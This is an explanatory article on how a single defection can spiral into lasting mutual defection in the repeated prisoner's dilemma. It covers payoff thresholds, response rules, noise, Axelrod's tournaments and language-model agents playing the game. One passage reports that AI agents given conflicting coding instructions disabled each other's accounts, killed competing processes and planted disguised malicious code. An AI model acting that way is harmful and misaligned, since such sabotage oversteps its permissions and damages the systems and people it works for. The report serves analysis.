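# How one defection can lead to lasting mutual defection between AI agents in repeated games

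## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what counts as collapse

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and remember earlier moves, so each can answer a defection with a defection. Game theorists have studied the game since 1950, mostly to learn how cooperation can survive between self-interested parties. More recently, researchers have had AI agents play it, including language models, which read the rules as text and write back a move. The game is just as useful for studying how cooperation fails, which a single defection can be enough to start.

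Take a game of ten rounds between players A and B. Both follow the same rule: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. In round 4, A defects by mistake. (C stands for cooperate, D for defect.)

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D | D | |
| B's move | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | |
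| A's points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

If A had not defected by mistake in round 4, each player would have finished with 30 points. The mistake gained A 2 points in that round but lost it 13 afterwards, a net loss of 11. B only followed the rule and also lost 11. Neither player can repair the damage alone, because from round 6 onwards a player who went back to cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1 per round, and the rule would keep the other player defecting.

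### The payoffs, and why repetition matters

The points in the example come from the most common version of the game. Each cell gives A's points first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T (temptation, 5) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward, 3) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment, 1) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff, 0) for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more in total by cooperating (6 points a round) than by taking turns exploiting each other (5 points a round). If the second inequality were reversed, taking turns would earn more than steady cooperation and would not count as a failure.

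In a single round, A scores more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

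Repetition changes the players' incentives because a move in one round can affect what the other player does in later rounds. How much this matters depends on the continuation probability, written δ, which is the chance that another round follows the current one. Game theorists also call it the shadow of the future. The game has only one round when δ = 0, while at δ = 0.9 the players can expect an average of nine more rounds after the current one.

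### What it takes to deter a betrayal

The rule in the opening example has a name, grim trigger. Suppose B follows it and A is wondering whether to defect. If A goes on cooperating, A can expect R now, δR from the next round, δ²R from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A defects, A gets T once. B then defects for ever, A's best reply is to defect as well, and A collects P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

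R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, this threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. Defecting gains A two points once and loses A two points in every later round, so A no longer benefits from defecting if it expects at least one later round. No other punishment can deter defection at a lower δ, because a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, and grim trigger already limits the defector to 1 point in every later round.

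Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder and needs a longer future. Against it, A can defect once, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and be back in mutual cooperation the round after. That detour pays T + δS over two rounds, where steady cooperation pays R + δR. Cooperation wins when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. (Defecting every other round only repeats the same trade, so it gives the same threshold. Defecting for ever earns exactly what it earns against grim trigger, so it calls only for δ ≥ 1/2.)

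Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played classic strategies and one another for the payoffs above. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so the continuation probabilities were 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two are above both thresholds. At 0.25, no threat of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile, so an agent that defects is following its incentives, and its defection should not count as a breakdown of cooperation.

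Meeting the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every δ, and the folk theorem of repeated games shows that there are many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives one version of the theorem: for any fraction between 0 and 1, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in that fraction of rounds. The theory shows that cooperation can hold, but not which equilibrium a pair will reach or whether a pair in a bad equilibrium will leave it.

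The threat that deters defection also causes the damage once someone has defected. Grim trigger deters at the lowest possible δ because its punishment never ends, which is also why each player lost eleven points after one slip in the example. Now suppose both players use tit-for-tat and A defects once by accident. If B retaliates as the rule requires, the two take turns defecting and B collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, whereas letting the defection pass would give B 3 in every round. Forgiving gives B more whenever δ is above 2/3, which is practically the same range in which tit-for-tat deters defection. So where the threat works, B does better by not carrying it out. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect, because it is a best reply to itself only as long as nobody has deviated.

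### Games with a known end

All of this assumes that the players never know which round is the last. If they do, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In round 10 of a ten-round game, both players defect because there is no later round in which to punish them. Both know this in round 9, and nothing they do then will change round 10, so they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that the players need not know the exact length, since an upper bound that both know about is enough. Payne and Alloui-Cros stopped every match at 30 rounds at the latest, so in principle the argument could apply to their matches. However, fewer than one match in twenty could run that long even at their lowest termination probability, and they don't list the cap as part of the prompt.

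Few people follow this argument when they play. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tried the game informally on "tutored" and "untutored" subjects in the early 1950s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither group followed it. In long games of fixed length, people play much as they do when the length is open, except in the last few rounds. The usual explanation is that backward induction requires more certainty than players have. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. They must also stay certain after watching the other player do something the theory rules out, such as cooperating eight times in a row. A small doubt on any of these points can make early cooperation sensible.

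Language models also depart from the prediction, and how far depends heavily on their instructions. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) had copies of OpenAI's GPT play five rounds against the same opponent and found cooperation significantly above zero in every condition. When the prompt gave both players a concern for fairness, they cooperated nearly 100% of the time. Two selfish players cooperated less than 10% of the time, which is close to what the theory predicts, and a fair player paired with a selfish one less than 20%. The result for fair pairs is weak evidence against backward induction, since a player who cares about fairness is no longer playing for the points in the table.

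Many experiments on language models use games of fixed length. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play finitely repeated games against each other, human-like strategies and people. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) covers both games whose length the players know from the start and games with an arbitrary number of rounds. When players know which round is last, a defection alone doesn't show that a player is retaliating. If both know the game ends at round 10, a player might defect in round 9 to punish a defection in round 8, or because it expects both to defect in round 10 whatever it does now.

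### Four strategies, and how a language model plays

Four rules for answering a defection come up again and again in this literature:

- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever.
- **Generous tit-for-tat** plays tit-for-tat, except that it answers a defection with cooperation at some fixed probability q.
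- **Win-stay, lose-shift** starts by cooperating, then repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S.

Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The designer chooses the value of q; Payne and Alloui-Cros set it at 10%.

A language-model agent has no rule of this kind written into it. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's set-up, the model received a new prompt before every move, containing the rules, the payoff table, the termination probability, the history of moves with the current opponent, and an instruction to maximise its total score. The model wrote out its reasoning and then one letter, C or D. It had no other memory of the match, so any continued retaliation had to come from how it interpreted the list of past moves.

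One of the published rationales shows how a model can misread its opponent's defections. Google's Gemini was playing generous tit-for-tat in a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round. Before its fourth move, it wrote that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once and seemed likely to defect again, so it defected. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates first and defects only in response to a defection, so its two defections in the first three rounds mean that Gemini had defected in rounds 1 and 2. Gemini mistook retaliation for hostility and used it as a reason to keep defecting.

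Models also bring prior knowledge of the game to the task. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized a repeated prisoner's dilemma from the task description, which didn't name the game, and that models mentioned tit-for-tat by name in their reasoning. When the experimenters flipped the reward table, GPT-4o went from never defecting in the first round to defecting in 35% of games with a reasoning step and 70% without one. Its written reasoning still got part of the new table wrong and kept the familiar story in which the defector goes free and the cooperator serves the longest sentence. A model's response to a defection may therefore depend partly on how its training text describes this game, as well as on the payoffs in the prompt.

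### Three different things called collapse

Writers on these games use words like "collapse" and "spiral" for outcomes that have little in common beyond a bad start.

In **alternating retaliation**, the players take turns defecting, each answering the other's last defection. Each earns 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players end up in this pattern after a single accidental defection. In **lasting mutual defection**, both players defect in every round and neither returns to cooperation, as in rounds 6 to 10 of the opening example. Each earns 1 point a round, so each loses 2 points a round compared with steady cooperation, four times the average loss in alternating retaliation.

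Even careful authors confuse alternating defection with mutual defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that one accidental defection can send two tit-for-tat players into a "death spiral" of mutual defections, but one accident only makes the players take turns defecting. It takes a further error for both to defect in the same round. Summary figures can also hide the difference. If an experiment reports that its agents cooperated half the time, every pair might have been taking turns, or half the pairs might have always cooperated while the other half never did. Researchers need the sequence of moves to distinguish these cases, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

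**Escalation** means that each act of retaliation does more harm than the last. It cannot happen in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the most harmful move in any round and the second defection does no more harm than the first. It requires a wider choice of actions, which agents with access to real software have. When the AI company Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Anthropic, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, describes agents that disabled one another's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. No payoff per round can describe this outcome, because the rules don't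 limit how much harm the next move can do.

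## How each response rule turns one defection into many

A single defection can lead to alternating retaliation, lasting mutual defection or no further defection, depending on how each player responds to it. In each trace below, two copies of a rule cooperate until player A defects once by accident. Game theorists call such random errors noise. Noise can be an error of execution, in which a player means to cooperate but defects, or an error of perception, in which one player misreads the other's move. The traces use an error of execution, or slip.

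### One slip between two copies of a rule

Two variants of tit-for-tat are more forgiving. **Tit-for-two-tats** defects only when the other player has defected twice in a row. **Contrite tit-for-tat**, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, also considers which player defected first. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe it by giving each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing. In that case the defection was justified, and the player stays in good standing. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

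In the table, each pair of letters shows A's move, then B's. The last column shows the combined points the two players lose compared with steady cooperation.

| Rule | Slip | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | Points the pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 1 in every round |
| Grim trigger | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD | 1, 1, then 4 in every round |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 5 in all |
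| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC | CD | CC | CC | CC | 2 in all |
| Tit-for-two-tats | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 1 in all |

Two tit-for-tat players never leave the alternating pattern, because their moves form two separate chains of replies. If A defects by mistake in round 4, B copies that defection in round 5, A copies B's in round 6, and so on. The other chain starts with B's cooperation in round 4, which A copies in round 5 and B copies in round 6. The mistake affects only the first chain, so every later round contains exactly one defection.

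Both players defect in the same round only if another slip hits the thread that is still cooperative, or if the players use a less forgiving rule. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* groups grim trigger and strict tit-for-tat as rules under which noise sets off cascades of retaliation, but the cascades are very different. Under grim trigger, a single slip leads to lasting mutual defection two rounds later, as in the ten-round example.

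When both players use win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, a single slip leads to one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. A earned 5 points with its slip, so it defects again. B earned 0, so it switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. One round of mutual defection is therefore not enough to diagnose a collapse.

Contrite tit-for-tat recovers because A treats B's retaliation as deserved. A's accidental defection put it in bad standing, so A cooperates in the next round while B defects and keeps its good standing. Both are then in good standing, so A does not retaliate. Each player has earned 5 once and 0 once, so they lose equally from the accident. Under tit-for-two-tats, B loses 3 points and A keeps the 2 it gained.

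These results all depend on the players moving at the same time. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied a version in which they take turns, and there one slip between two tit-for-tat players does lead to unbroken mutual punishment. A defects, B copies A, A copies B, and every move from then on is a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift no longer recovers either, and instead repeats a cycle of six turns. Firm but fair, a rule that defects only after it has cooperated and been defected on, recovers when players take turns but alternates for ever when they move together. Agents that reply to each other's latest action are playing something closer to the turn-taking game, so they can fall into a real "death spiral" of mutual defection.

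### Repeated slips and the four-state chain

A long game with noise contains many slips, and later ones can undo or worsen the effects of earlier ones, so tracing a single slip is not enough to find the long-run result. That result is easiest to work out for memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Four probabilities describe such a strategy. They are the chances of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first.

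| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can also estimate these four numbers for an agent that has no written rule, such as a language model. These estimates make up the agent's response profile.

If noise gives each move a small probability ε of coming out wrong, a player that intends to cooperate with probability p does so with probability (1 − 2ε)p + ε, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025). A player that always intends to cooperate therefore does so with probability 1 − ε, and one that always intends to defect cooperates with probability ε.

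The game is now a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. The states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with A's move first. To get from one to another, multiply the two players' probabilities, remembering that B sees the round with its own move first. From CD, for example, the chance that both cooperate next is A's probability after CD times B's probability after DC. For two tit-for-tat players with a 1% error rate, the chain looks like this:

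| Present round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| CD | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| DC | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| DD | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so if the pair is equally likely to be in any of the four states now, it is equally likely to be in any of them in the next round. With errors present, no other long-run distribution is possible. Two tit-for-tat players therefore spend a quarter of their time in each state and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as two players choosing by coin toss.

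That result doesn't depend on the error rate. Each slip flips one of the two threads from cooperation to defection or back, so in the long run each thread spends half its time in defection. A lower error rate only keeps the pair in each pattern longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. But the average applies to very long games. If each move has a 1% chance of error, a ten-round match has an 82% chance of containing no slips.

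Grim trigger does much worse. At 1% error per move, the chance that at least one player slips in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. Both players then defect for good, apart from occasional accidental cooperation, which doesn't end the defection. Boerlijst and colleagues use a memory-one version of the rule that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Players using it defect after their own slips as well as the other player's, so mutual defection begins one round sooner. Cooperation can resume under this version, but only if both players cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds. Two such players both cooperate in only half a percent of rounds.

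### How long a generous player keeps retaliating

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Wu and Axelrod, distinguishes three remedies for slips: adding generosity to a reciprocating rule, adding contrition to it, or using Pavlov instead. Generosity is the easiest to adjust because its strength is a single number, the probability q of answering a defection with cooperation.

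Suppose A slips against another generous tit-for-tat player. B retaliates with probability 1 − q. If B does, A faces a defection in its turn and retaliates with probability 1 − q, and so on until someone forgives. The chance that the exchange reaches a k-th retaliation is (1 − q)^k. Adding these chances up for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of retaliations:

(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + … = (1 − q)/q.

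When each agent forgives a defection with probability q, one slip leads to an average of nine retaliations at q = 0.1 and two at q = 1/3. Tit-for-tat is the case q = 0, where the number has no limit. The pair loses 1 point in the round of the slip and 1 point for each retaliation, so it loses 1/q points in all on average, which is 10 points at q = 0.1 and 3 at q = 1/3.

Nine retaliations is a lot in a short match. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's longest matches, q and the chance of the match ending after each round were both 10%, so a feud between two such players would be about as likely to stop because the match ended as because one of them forgave.

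### The limit on generosity

A larger q ends feuds sooner, but it also lowers the expected penalty for defecting on purpose. A player who defects once against generous tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R, or 2 points, from the defection. In the next round the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and if that happens, the defector loses R − S, or 3 points. The defection has no expected net gain as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, which means q ≤ 1/3.

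A player who defects in every round earns T with probability q and P otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. That is no better than the 3 points of steady cooperation as long as q ≤ 1/2. Nowak and Sigmund's limit on generosity is the smaller of these two bounds:

q ≤ min { 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) } = min { 1/3, 1/2 } = 1/3.

This is why the generous tit-for-tat in Boerlijst and colleagues lets one defection in three pass.

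The formula assumes that the game goes on forever. If the game may end before retaliation comes, the threat of retaliation is weaker, and the limit on forgiveness that still deters a single defection becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)), where δ is the probability that the game continues. The limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and 0.11 at δ = 0.75, so the 10% that Payne and Alloui-Cros chose is only just within it at 0.75. The limit falls to zero at δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which tit-for-tat itself can deter a defection.

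Frequent errors make forgiveness more useful, but they also lower the limit on how much a stable rule can forgive. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives this limit for a turn-taking game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. If a rule is to remain a stable basis for cooperation, a player who cooperated and met a defection can forgive with probability at most 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b), where ε is the error rate. With c/b = 2/3, the limit is 1/3 without errors, 0.32 at 1% error and 0.17 at 10%. At that ratio, no stable cooperative rule of this kind exists once ε reaches 1/6. The limit falls because cooperation is worthwhile only if players treat cooperators better than defectors, and errors blur that difference.

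### What forgiveness costs against a constant defector

The rules differ most in how they fare against a player who never cooperates. The table gives average points per round in a long game. The first column of figures is for two copies of a rule playing each other, with slips 1% of the time. The other two columns are for a game against a constant defector, with no slips and the opening rounds left out.

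| Rule | With its own copy | Against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-two-tats forgives a single defection and still resists a constant defector, but a subtler opponent can exploit it. A player who defects every other round never triggers its retaliation and averages 4 points, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) attributes this weakness to predictability, which generous tit-for-tat avoids by forgiving at random. A longer memory doesn't necessarily make a rule exploitable, though. *Conditional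 cooperation with longer memory* examines rules that react to the other player's last several moves and finds that almost all of the stable cooperative ones remain approximate equilibria when errors are very rare.

Win-stay, lose-shift gives up the most in exchange for its ability to recover. Against a constant defector, it cooperates and earns 0, switches to defecting and earns 1, then switches back and earns 0 again. As *The Pavlov Strategy* notes, it cooperates with such an opponent half the time, whereas tit-for-tat does so only by mistake. The defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, so it averages (T + P)/2 = 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

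In a very long game, win-stay, lose-shift can deter defection only if R is greater than (T + P)/2, and at the payoffs used here the two are equal. In the single-slip example, A scored 5 and then 1, the same total as in two rounds of cooperation, while B lost 5 points. A would therefore have lost nothing by defecting deliberately. When the game may end after any round, A comes out slightly ahead on average, because the 5 comes first and the round worth 1 point might never take place. The exact condition in Boerlijst and colleagues is T + δP < R + δR, which no δ below 1 can satisfy at these payoffs.

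So the good reputation of win-stay, lose-shift depends partly on the payoffs. Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) drew attention to the rule by reporting its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. When Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations that included rules based on standing, 20 of 100 populations settled on win-stay, lose-shift or something close to it at T = 3.5, and none did at T = 5.5.

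A longer punishment can deter defection at lower values of δ. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant called prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A deliberate defection against it earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating, so prudent Pavlov deters defection whenever δ is above about 0.62. However, each accidental defection now loses the pair 9 points instead of 5.

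### Misread moves and mismatched partners

Contrite tit-for-tat does well in the table because both players agree on who is to blame. They stop agreeing when one of them misperceives a move. Suppose A mistakes B's cooperation for a defection. A defects in the next round and counts this as justified. B did cooperate, so it counts A's defection as unprovoked and retaliates. A already counts the matter as settled, so it treats B's retaliation as a new offence. The two end up in alternating retaliation at 2.5 points a round, with each counting only the other's defections as unjustified. Gemini made a related mistake when it interpreted generous tit-for-tat's retaliation as hostility.

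Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a misread move as easily as from a slip. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, A believes it earned 0 and switches to defecting. After A defects, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperating. They don't need to agree on who defected first, because mutual defection sends both back to cooperation. Prudent Pavlov also recovers from misreadings.

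Recovery is less certain when the two players follow different rules. Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift each recover from a slip when playing their own copy, but not when playing each other. If the win-stay, lose-shift player slips, it earns 5 and defects again, just as its partner retaliates. Both earn 1, so it switches to cooperating, but its partner defects once more in response to the last defection. The win-stay, lose-shift player earns 0 and switches back to defecting as its partner returns to cooperating. This is the same position as after the slip, so the cycle repeats, with each player averaging 2 points a round, until another slip breaks it. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that over a long game with rare errors, the pair cooperates in a third of all rounds, so each player averages 2.33 points, barely more than each would earn if both played tit-for-tat.

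## What computer tournaments and human experiments found

Agents rarely play against exact copies of themselves, so how well a rule does depends on which other rules it meets. Axelrod tested this in tournaments between programs that other people had written. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the first tournament, whose entrants were mostly experts in game theory. Axelrod received fourteen programs and added one that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, at the payoffs used here. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto.

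Axelrod then sent his analysis to anyone who wanted to enter a second tournament. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) analysed the 62 entries, which came from professors and computer hobbyists in six countries. This time the players did not know when a game would end. Each pair played five games of different lengths, averaging 151 rounds. All the entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, but only Rapoport submitted it, and it won again.

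### How tit-for-tat won without outscoring anyone

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only when the opponent defected in the previous round, so by the end the opponent has defected either as many times as tit-for-tat or once more. The players score the same in a round when they make the same move, and when only one defects, the defector scores 5 points more than the other. Tit-for-tat therefore either ties or loses by 5 points.

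The tournaments ranked programs by total points, so narrowly beating an opponent was worth little. A program that always defects beats tit-for-tat by 204 points to 199 over 200 rounds, but two programs that cooperate throughout get 600 each. Tit-for-tat came first because it reached long runs of cooperation with more opponents than the other programs did.

Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice and the other seven were not. Nice programs always cooperated with each other, so their scores differed because they responded differently when other programs defected. The lowest-scoring nice program was FRIEDMAN, which played grim trigger. Once an opponent defected, FRIEDMAN defected for the rest of the game, even against opponents that would have gone back to cooperating after a single punishment.

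### The match between tit-for-tat and JOSS

In one match from the first tournament, tit-for-tat and a program called JOSS went from steady cooperation to alternating retaliation and then to lasting mutual defection. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses this match to show how a defection can echo. Like tit-for-tat, JOSS always defected after the other player defected, but it also defected 10% of the time after the other player cooperated.

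| Rounds | What happened | Tit-for-tat's points | JOSS's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperated | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | JOSS defected in even rounds, tit-for-tat in odd rounds | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defected | 176 | 176 |
| Total | | 236 | 241 |

In round 6 JOSS defected without provocation. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, just as JOSS returned to cooperation. JOSS retaliated in round 8, and the two took turns defecting through round 24. In round 25 tit-for-tat defected in turn, but JOSS made another unprovoked defection instead of cooperating. Both programs had now defected in the same round, and since neither ever cooperated after the other defected, they kept defecting for the remaining 175 rounds.

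The second unprovoked defection did far more damage than the first. Together, the pair scored 723 points fewer than the 1,200 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. They lost 19 of those points in the 19 rounds of alternating retaliation and 704 in the 176 rounds of mutual defection. JOSS finished 5 points ahead because it had defected one more time than tit-for-tat before mutual defection began.

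The timing was close to what one would expect from JOSS's rule. While the players were taking turns, JOSS had an opportunity to defect without provocation every second round. Round 25 was its tenth opportunity, and with a 10% chance of defecting each time, the average wait is ten opportunities.

Axelrod pointed out a source of losses that many entrants had overlooked. JOSS defected in round 6, tit-for-tat defected in response in round 7, and JOSS defected in response to that in round 8. By retaliating against retaliation, JOSS prolonged its own punishment. A designer who considers only whether the other player will punish a defection misses most of the loss, which comes from the player's own reply to the punishment.

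### How much forgiveness the tournaments rewarded

Axelrod later found that a more forgiving program, tit-for-two-tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample to show them the format. It would have avoided some of the feuds that lost tit-for-tat points, including those that start with a single defection.

DOWNING, which finished tenth, could also have won. It tried to work out whether its opponent was responsive by estimating how likely the opponent was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after DOWNING defected. It started both estimates at 50%, which amounted to assuming that the opponent was unresponsive. Defecting always scores more against such an opponent, so DOWNING defected in the first two rounds of every game. Many opponents punished it before it had learned how they responded, and those games started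 badly. Axelrod found that DOWNING would have won by a large margin if it had started by assuming that its opponents were responsive.

Neither result carried over to the second tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, and it came 24th. Revised versions of DOWNING finished in the bottom half. Some of the new entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, TESTER, defected in the first round to see whether the opponent would retaliate. If it did, TESTER cooperated once as an apology and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise TESTER soon began defecting every other round, which tit-for-two-tats never punishes. TESTER itself came only 46th, but it took enough points from forgiving programs to push them down the ranking. How well a forgiving program scores therefore depends on how many of its opponents try to exploit forgiveness.

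### Whether tit-for-tat's reputation holds up

The code from the first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs running again. Some of the programs make random choices, so a program could have won a single tournament by luck. The researchers ran the whole tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.88 points a round, just ahead of Borufsen's program at 2.86.

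Borufsen's program is mostly tit-for-tat, with one mechanism for getting out of alternating defections and another for recovering from mutual defection, the two outcomes that ruined the match with JOSS. Every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time, and if so, it switches to defecting. These additions gained it little in the original field, where programs cooperated in 75% of rounds and feuds were fairly uncommon. Many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat after reading that it won the first tournament.

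Tit-for-tat's lead survived small changes to that field. Knight and colleagues tried adding every combination of one to four strategies from a set of 209 newer ones, and tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on how many were added. It did much worse when all 209 joined at once. Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came 16th out of 272, and tit-for-tat finished below it. Most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by automated search instead of writing by hand. They cooperated strongly with one another but took advantage of weaker opponents.

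### What noise did to the rankings

Axelrod had also tested errors by rerunning the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread the other's last move. Tit-for-tat won again, and he concluded that it was fairly robust to moderate error. Molander's analysis seems to contradict this, since it found that even very rare errors badly damage a pair of tit-for-tat players.

Both findings can be correct, because a tournament only ranks programs against one another. At a 1% error rate, two copies of tit-for-tat average about 2.5 points a round over 200 rounds, half a point below full cooperation, and the average falls toward 2.25 over more rounds. A program can still win with that loss if its competitors lose as much. Tit-for-tat's competitors probably lost points too, since seven of the fifteen programs in that field were ready to defect first and many of the rest were unforgiving.

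Tit-for-tat lost its lead when Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament, which had a larger field, with a 1% chance that each move would come out as its opposite. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves. Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit-for-tat finished behind it. The researchers note that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants had written their programs for games without errors and might have added ways to correct errors if they had expected any.

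The winner of the noisy tournament cooperated in 61% of rounds, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Generosity helps when two retaliating players meet, but in a mixed field it also benefits opponents that defect on purpose. In a separate tournament without noise, which added a set of strategies from later research, generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 came third and ordinary tit-for-tat came fourth. Another generous rule won. The field in that tournament was highly cooperative, so generosity was less risky.

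### Which strategies people use

Human subjects don't submit programs, so researchers have to infer their strategies from their moves. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette did this in 2011 for repeated games without errors. They estimated what share of subjects used each of six candidate strategies, choosing the shares that made the observed moves most likely. According to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), always defecting and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the data.

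That mix of strategies makes the opening move a gamble. A tit-for-tat player does well against another tit-for-tat player but loses the first round to someone who always defects. One way to weigh the risk is to suppose that the other player is equally likely to be either. Playing tit-for-tat is then at least as good as always defecting when

(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S,

which means δ ≥ 0.6 at the payoffs used here. In experiments without errors, this condition predicts fairly well whether people cooperate. It did much less well in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, where errors were common.

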